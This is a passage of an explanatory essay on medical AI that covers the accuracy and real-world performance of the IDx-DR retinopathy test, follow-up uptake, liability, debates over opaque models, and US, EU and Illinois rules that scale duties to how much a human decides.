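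The FDA authorised the test in April 2018, the first time it had allowed an AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA argues that a missed case is less dangerous because retinopathy progresses slowly and the next screening offers another chance to find it. A test that misses 12.6% of cases would miss only 1.6% twice in a row if misses were independent, but they probably aren't. When operators repeated the whole test ten times on each of 24 people, every usable result agreed for 23 of them. An eye that the software misreads this year may well be misread again next year unless the disease has become more obvious.

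### Other clinics, other patients

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software gave a result for only 63% of 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not photograph 10.5% of the patients, and the software rejected the photographs of another 26%. The hospital used no eye drops, which nearly a quarter of the American participants had needed, and did not allow retakes after the photographs were submitted. Much of the difference between the German and American results is therefore due to procedure rather than the model.

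The patients without a result were older and had smaller pupils, and failures were especially common among people with cataracts or swelling at the centre of the retina. The test therefore failed more often for some of the people who had the most to gain from screening. With practice, a medical student's share of unusable photographs fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, but it rose to 19% after a break of more than six months.

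Of the patients the German system graded, 26 (4.8%) received a milder grade than an eye doctor gave after a full examination, and two of them had severe disease. A doctor who graded the same photographs also chose a milder grade for 23 of the 26, which suggests that some of the damage lay outside the picture, where even a fully interpretable model would have missed it. Overestimates were much more common, at 41%. Hunfeld and colleagues concluded that a physician should continue to supervise the system.

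The AI's measured sensitivity can depend heavily on how disease is defined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch evaluation in which three retinal specialists graded eye photographs from people with type 2 diabetes by two recognised sets of criteria. The AI's sensitivity was 91% by one set and 68% by the other. For sight-threatening disease it was only about 62% to 64%, although the AI had found 37 of 38 such cases in the American trial.

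### Whether patients go to the specialist

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 either to have the AI test at their diabetes clinic or to get a referral to an eye care provider, with some education about why the eye examination mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an eye examination, but only 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group did so within six months.

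The AI flagged 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the control group, but the comparison favours the AI because the 25 had just heard that they had eye disease, while the controls had heard only that they should have a check. Measured against a retina specialist's review, the AI had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 had no disease. The test was not authorised for this age group, and Abràmoff was one of the researchers.

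Studies of other screening programmes had similar results. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI-assisted screening, though the results varied widely. The review attributes the increase to the redesign of care around the AI as well as to the technology, since staff can explain an immediate result and book an appointment before the patient leaves.

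A clinic may not need full automation to improve follow-up attendance. In the American study *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, IDx-DR assisted human graders instead of replacing them, and 35.5% of patients attended follow-up within three months, compared with 12% in the control group. The study was not randomised. These studies counted appointments, so they can't show how many people kept their sight because of the test.

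### Who is responsible for a wrong result

A doctor who signs an AI scribe's note takes responsibility for it, but it would be odd to make a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs responsible for an AI's diagnosis from them. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports that the manufacturer of IDx-DR assumes contractual liability in place of clinicians, and calls the arrangement exceptional. In *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, Digital Diagnostics welcomed the American Medical Association's position that the developers of autonomous systems should manage questions of liability.

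This gives the developer a financial reason to keep the error rate low, and the developer, unlike a clinic, can change the model. The contract's limits and exclusions determine how well it protects a clinic. A contract between the two companies also doesn't by itself stop a patient from suing the clinic.

Under this arrangement, the developer answers for the error if the software reports no disease when good photographs show obvious bleeding. The clinic would struggle to blame the developer if it had used an unapproved camera, tested someone whose retinopathy was already known, or failed to pass on a positive result. Responsibility is harder to assign if both the operator and the software's quality check accepted a blurred photograph.

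The clinic also has to explain the result. Under the instructions in the FDA summary, physicians should review the result, immediately refer patients who test positive, and strongly encourage the others to test again. They should also tell patients that the test does not treat retinopathy and cannot rule out other eye diseases. Federal rules in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices* require a warning that this kind of software gives "a screening diagnosis only" and that follow-up care is critical.

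The AI tests for only one disease, but a patient with a negative result could easily conclude that her eyes are healthy and skip an examination that would have found glaucoma. In the 2017 trial, 11 people had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma. The AI was not designed to detect this and did not flag six of them.

FDA oversight mainly concerns the product, and nobody at the clinic repeats the diagnosis. Jacque Engle of Digital Diagnostics nevertheless told AdvaMed's *The Insight Series* (2026) that patients need not worry about AI replacing their clinicians when there is FDA clearance and oversight. Reports of harm are also a weak check, because a patient whose retinopathy the software missed may lose sight years later, and people may not connect the loss with the test. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* listing for this type of device shows one adverse event,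 a 2025 case involving glaucoma and raised eye pressure.

### Is testing a substitute for understanding?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended the use of opaque models in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. Plausible theories about how treatments work have also often been wrong. London concluded that medicine should demand careful evidence that a model is accurate for a particular task and restrict it to that task, rather than insist that people understand how the model works.

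The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in the same year that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions when an understandable one performs as well. She did not think explanations added afterwards would solve the problem. She also disputed that understandable models are usually less accurate, especially for data that fit in a table. For images, she described understandable models that compare parts of a new picture with typical examples.

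LumineticsCore suits London's argument unusually well. The version in the trial was locked, so every participant was tested with the same model. It gave a yes-or-no result on one narrow question, and expert readers could determine the correct answer for each patient. Abràmoff's team could therefore count the false positives and false negatives without knowing why they occurred. A clinic that uses the same version and camera on similar patients has good reason to rely on those counts.

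Rudin worries that a model can be right for the wrong reasons. Her example is a network that read chest X-rays and picked up on the word "portable", which described the type of machine, not the patient's lungs. If sicker patients are more often X-rayed with portable machines, such a network can score well in one hospital and fail in another. Someone who understood how the model worked might notice the problem before the second hospital bought it.

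The FDA's restrictions on LumineticsCore reflect this danger. The agency authorised the original test for a single model of camera, and Digital Diagnostics has to follow a protocol that sets out which changes need a new submission. Unlike a drug, whose molecule stays the same from one clinic to the next, the system may be used with different cameras. When the company adapted it to a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one lower-contrast picture of each eye, it ran a new study at eight primary care sites, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Retesting is the right response for a model that nobody can fully understand, but it is slow and expensive.

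It is also uncertain how well these systems work in new populations. The 2017 trial found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but only 12 of the 819 people analysed were Asian, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that a different AI system, tested at a public health centre in India, caught 99.6% of retinopathy but only 26.5% of cases of swelling at the centre of the retina. Local testing revealed this serious weakness, which was not apparent from the overall figure.

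Trials are least reliable at revealing rare failures. The AI detected all 16 people in the 2017 trial who had proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. By the calculation used for Utah's renewals, that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 17%. A larger trial would narrow the range, but no trial can include every unusual combination of diseases or lighting.

The design of LumineticsCore partly meets Rudin's demand, because its detectors look for signs that eye doctors already recognise. This can help explain groups of errors. Abràmoff and colleagues suspect that specificity was lower in people under 65 because younger retinas have a shiny surface that the software can mistake for fatty deposits. However, the clinic receives only the final result. If the software also marked any apparent bleeding on the photograph, the specialist receiving the referral could check it,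 although such marks can also mislead reviewers.

For this test, London's argument seems stronger, provided that clinics stay within the trial's conditions. None of these studies compared LumineticsCore with a fully understandable model, and rejecting a tested system for an untested one would be hard to justify to patients who otherwise go unscreened. If such a model matched LumineticsCore's accuracy, Rudin would be right that there was little reason to keep the opaque one.

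### Why conversation is harder to test

London's argument is much harder to apply to a chatbot that talks with patients. LumineticsCore can return one of two diagnoses or none, whereas a chatbot can produce a practically unlimited number of replies, each of which also depends on what the patient wrote before. Testers can try thousands of conversations and still not try anything similar to one in which a patient mentions an eating disorder while asking about lunch.

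Conversation also has no reference standard like the one the Wisconsin reading centre provided for retinal photographs. Specialists can disagree about a retina, as the Dutch results show, but they can write down criteria and apply them to the same photograph. Two good therapists might answer a distressed patient quite differently without either being wrong. Without an agreed set of correct replies, researchers can't calculate sensitivity or specificity for the whole conversation.

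Developers can still measure whether patients get better, as the Therabot trial did, much as medicine tests a drug whose mechanism is unknown. A randomised trial against a credible alternative could show that a fixed version of a chatbot helps patients on average. But an average improvement in depression scores doesn't rule out a dangerous reply to one person in a thousand, which only a very large trial would be likely to detect. Developers can make the chatbot easier to test by narrowing its task, for example by having it ask a fixed set of questions about sleep and pass every other subject to a person.

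## Laws that depend on how much the human decides

LumineticsCore needed the FDA's authorisation before American clinics could use it, but some medical software needs none as long as a clinician can check its advice. US device law, EU data protection law, the EU's AI Act and an Illinois statute on therapy all impose duties or limits that depend on how much of a decision a person makes. All four are in force, although the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Most plans to divide liability by level of automation are still proposals.

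### When software counts as a medical device

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance is not binding, and the current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes only a minor correction to one from 6 January. Software is exempt if its developer intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

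1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's blood pressure or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

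Software that fails any of these criteria is a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective before the developer sells it. LumineticsCore fails because it analyses photographs. Software that recommends treatment directly to patients fails because its user is not a professional. The FDA also lists sepsis alarms as devices, even when they use only information from the patient's record.

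Software that lists treatments for kidney failure can be exempt. In the FDA's example, it follows a named practice guideline and shows the doctor how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and whether any expected information is missing. She can then repeat the matching herself.

### What changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer the clinician a list of options to be exempt, which was awkward when only one option made sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

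*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that this is a choice not to enforce the law, so the FDA can withdraw it. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA did not explain how a developer should decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate.

The FDA also changed its main reason for objecting to time-critical software, from the third criterion, on recommendations, to the fourth. A clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape enforcement, but the same program is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The guidance sets no general time cut-off between these cases.

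The FDA also moved automation bias to the fourth criterion, and says the bias increases in urgent situations because users can't adequately consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticises the agency for supporting this concern with a single aerospace paper from 2004. More recent experiments show that the concern is sound, but the doctors in them also followed wrong advice when they had plenty of time. Treating software for urgent situations as a device therefore deals with only part of the problem.

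### Can anyone review the basis of an opaque recommendation?

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how they built and tested the software, including the data and the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the software show the clinician relevant information about the individual patient. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary.

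In one of the FDA's examples, a program reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and discloses a summary of its performance. The FDA still classes the program as a device because that general description doesn't show the doctor which information the program used, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

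Suppose the developer disclosed all of this. The doctor could check that the breast density in the record was correct and judge whether the test patients resembled her own. She would also learn that density had mattered most for this patient. But if the model were a neural network, she couldn't follow how it combined density with the other inputs, or tell whether it had given density too much weight. A description of the data and validation helps her decide whether to trust the tool in general, but it doesn't let her review how the model reached a particular result.

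LLMs make the difficulty worse. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on liability for misdiagnosis, argues that LLMs fail the FDA's test if we take it seriously. No clinician can usefully inspect the probabilities behind an answer, and the model's explanation is generated text, like the answer itself. The explanation may cite sources that don't exist or don't support the claim.

The "basis" of a recommendation, as the law uses the word, could mean the medical evidence for it. If an LLM recommends a drug and quotes a guideline, a doctor who opens the guideline can judge the advice without knowing how the model produced it. This reading seems sensible, but it only works if the doctor checks the original guideline. A risk score that a network learned from thousands of records may have no guideline to check.

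Lawyers interpret the new guidance differently. Gonzalez and Newberger think developers can now disclose less detail about complex or proprietary algorithms, while Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the more of a "black box" the software is to clinicians, the greater the risk that the FDA will classify it as a device. Covington says the agency has not explained how generative AI could meet the criteria. It mentions chatbots for clinicians and AI-generated prescription renewals as open cases.

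### When a score is already a decision

One protection in EU data protection law depends on whether a person took part in the decision at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent, but a person who consents can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

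An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. Laux reports that a group of European data protection authorities anticipated this and insisted that oversight be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture".

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

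The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could have been left without an explanation of the score, because the lender couldn't give one and SCHUFA would not have had to.

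This test depends on what the recipient does with the output, whereas the US exemption depends on what the developer intends. SCHUFA could not avoid the test by labelling its scores "for information only". Suppose a health insurer uses a score from an outside company's software to decide whether to pay for a patient's home nursing, and its staff follow the score in 98 of 100 cases. By the same reasoning, the company that produces the score might be making automated decisions. A sepsis score is less likely to count as an automated decision, because a clinician examines the patient and dismisses many alerts.

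The test's weak point is that the Court gave no threshold for "strongly". A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't settle the matter, since the insurer's staff might never check the score, or might check every case and find it usually right.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court ruled on what a person can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found the customer's finances too weak. The GDPR entitles such customers to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the company behind the score must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator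 or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. A company can do this even with an opaque model, by changing one item and running the model again. But changing one item at a time can give a misleading answer. If a customer has two late payments and the model rejects anyone with at least one, removing either doesn't change the result, so neither appears to matter, even though removing both would change it. This kind of explanation can help someone contest a decision, but it doesn't make the model readable.

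### Divided duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on both developers, which it calls providers, and deployers. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include software for credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and many medical devices.

Article 13 requires the developer to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The system's instructions for use must cover its accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with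 the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

For triage software, the developer would have to tell the hospital if the software often underestimates the risk to older patients, and give the nurse a way to change the proposed order of patients. The hospital would have to train the nurse and allow her to change the order. The developer would be at fault if the software had no override, and the hospital would be at fault if it reprimanded nurses for using the override.

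These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Laux's 2023 study of the draft Act found that it required effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. The final text has much the same weakness. It requires competent overseers without specifying their qualifications, and a hospital could train its staff and install an override button but still have reviewers who miss most errors. The European Parliament had also proposed that overseers should not intervene where this would increase risks or worsen the system's performance. Article 14 of the final Act omits this limit,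 although reviewers who overturn correct outputs can introduce more errors than they correct.

Laux also warns that developers and deployers become harder to tell apart when a system keeps learning from its users. Article 25 of the final Act partly addresses this by giving the developer's duties to any deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system.

Under EU device law, software that informs a diagnosis or treatment normally belongs at least to class IIa, and to a higher class if a wrong decision could seriously harm or kill the patient. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law uses the software's intended purpose to distinguish informing a decision from driving it, while the software's real influence depends on how people behave. A developer can truthfully intend a score to inform doctors, who then follow it almost every time. *SCHUFA* addressed this gap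 between intended and real influence for credit scores, but device classification still starts from the intended purpose.

### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois reserves certain tasks for people. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary work, such as keeping therapy notes. The therapist remains fully responsible for the output. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the patient must receive written notice and give consent.

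A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Companies may not offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

The collaborative LLM for insomnia that Stade and colleagues describe could therefore draft a sleep schedule for a therapist to approve. A service like Therabot would be unlawful even if staff read every message, because the chatbot itself conducts the therapy. The law is easy to apply in such cases because a regulator doesn't need to understand the model to see that it is talking to patients.

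The ban is less effective against chatbots that people use for therapy but that aren't offered as therapy. The Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and a general-purpose chatbot might not be presented as a therapist. A person with depression could lose access to a supervised chatbot tested in a trial and turn to an unsupervised one that nobody has tested for treating depression.

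Experts disagree about whether the law should permanently require a human in the loop. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman argues that it must, because no one has shown that AI can evaluate its own workings without bias. The legal scholar Hank Greely would require a human only until developers prove that AI alone works at least as well. Nicholas Jacobson, who worked on Therabot, thinks that oversight should depend on evidence of safety and that no generative AI is yet ready to treat people independently.

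Illinois's rule fits the present evidence, on which even Jacobson favours human oversight. But it has no procedure for relaxing the ban if the evidence improves, so a chatbot with excellent results in large trials would still need new legislation. The rule on treatment plans has a different weakness, which is that a therapist can satisfy it by approving a draft she has barely read.

### Proposals to grade duties and liability

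The FDA is considering its own scale for generative AI devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes an FDA paper from August 2026 with a scale that would rate devices partly by how independently they act, from giving information, through directing someone's action, to acting with or without supervision. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the examples of a health risk score at the low end and prescribing medication at the high end. The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The FDA's paper invites comments but doesn't change any rules.

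*The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal about who should pay for harm. It suggests that a doctor's responsibility should rise with her control over the decision and fall as the algorithm becomes more opaque, and it divides medical AI into four types.

| Type of AI | Zhang's example | Who would be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Software that turns speech into medical records | The doctor, fully |
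| Advisor | Software that tells types of stroke apart on scans | The doctor for the clinical decision, and the developer for defects she could not have found by careful review |
| Collaborative | An intensive care system whose pump gives a drug after the doctor confirms the plan | Largely the patient, if the doctor has explained enough, while the developer and hospital answer for the process |
| Autonomous | A surgical robot that works alone within set limits | Mainly the developer if the robot exceeds what the patient authorised, and otherwise mainly the patient |

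The rule for advisors is the most persuasive, because it distinguishes a doctor who ignored a visible mistake from one who could not have found it. The rule for tools is too simple for AI scribes. Zhang treats a tool as an extension of the doctor's senses that relays objective facts, but a scribe built on an LLM also selects what to include, and its omissions are hard to notice.

The rules for collaborative and autonomous AI are harder to defend, because they shift responsibility to the patient. Zhang's principle ties responsibility to control, and a patient has little control over either kind of system. In the intensive care example, the doctor still decides whether the drug is given, because the pump doesn't deliver it until she confirms. A patient who agrees to robotic surgery accepts its known risks, but that doesn't mean the patient should bear the cost of a software defect.

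If applied consistently, the principle would move responsibility from the clinician to the organisations that control the system. The developer would be responsible for defects and misleading claims about accuracy, and the hospital for choosing a suitable product, setting its thresholds and giving reviewers enough time. Some companies have accepted part of this responsibility by agreement, including the maker of LumineticsCore and, in Utah, Doctronic.

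EU law already shifts some liability towards developers. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Injured people do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A model's opacity is therefore less of an obstacle to a patient's claim, which increases the maker's risk of liability.

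### The reviewer who takes the blame

Suppose a hospital sends a doctor 240 AI-written prescription renewals in a four-hour shift, which gives her one minute for each. She approves one with a dangerous dose. She would take the blame under a rule that holds the approving clinician responsible, although the developer built the model and the hospital set the pace. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

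The World Health Organization made a similar objection in its 2021 guidance on AI for health. As Zhang recounts, it warned that doctors could become "scapegoats" for technical decisions beyond their control while developers escape responsibility. The danger is greatest where a law requires a human to approve each output, regardless of whether she could have found the error. A company would then have a reason to keep a reviewer even if she catches almost nothing, because she takes on the liability.

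If reviewers had no responsibility at all, a doctor would have less reason to read what she approves. A court could instead ask what a careful doctor would have found given the same minute and the same information. The doctor should be responsible for missing a wrong dose that stood out on the screen, but the hospital should be responsible if finding it meant opening three old laboratory reports and she had no time to do so. The FDA already accepts that a clinician without enough time can't independently review a recommendation, and courts could apply the same reasoning when assigning blame.

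Doctors may also face blame for not using AI. Tambone and colleagues propose the term "professional exigibility" for the question of when an AI capability is so well validated, accessible and established that a professional can reasonably be expected to consider it. Once a tool reaches that point, a doctor who rejects a correct recommendation may have to justify herself as much as one who accepts a wrong one. If she expects more legal trouble for disagreeing with the software than for following it, she has another reason to approve its errors.
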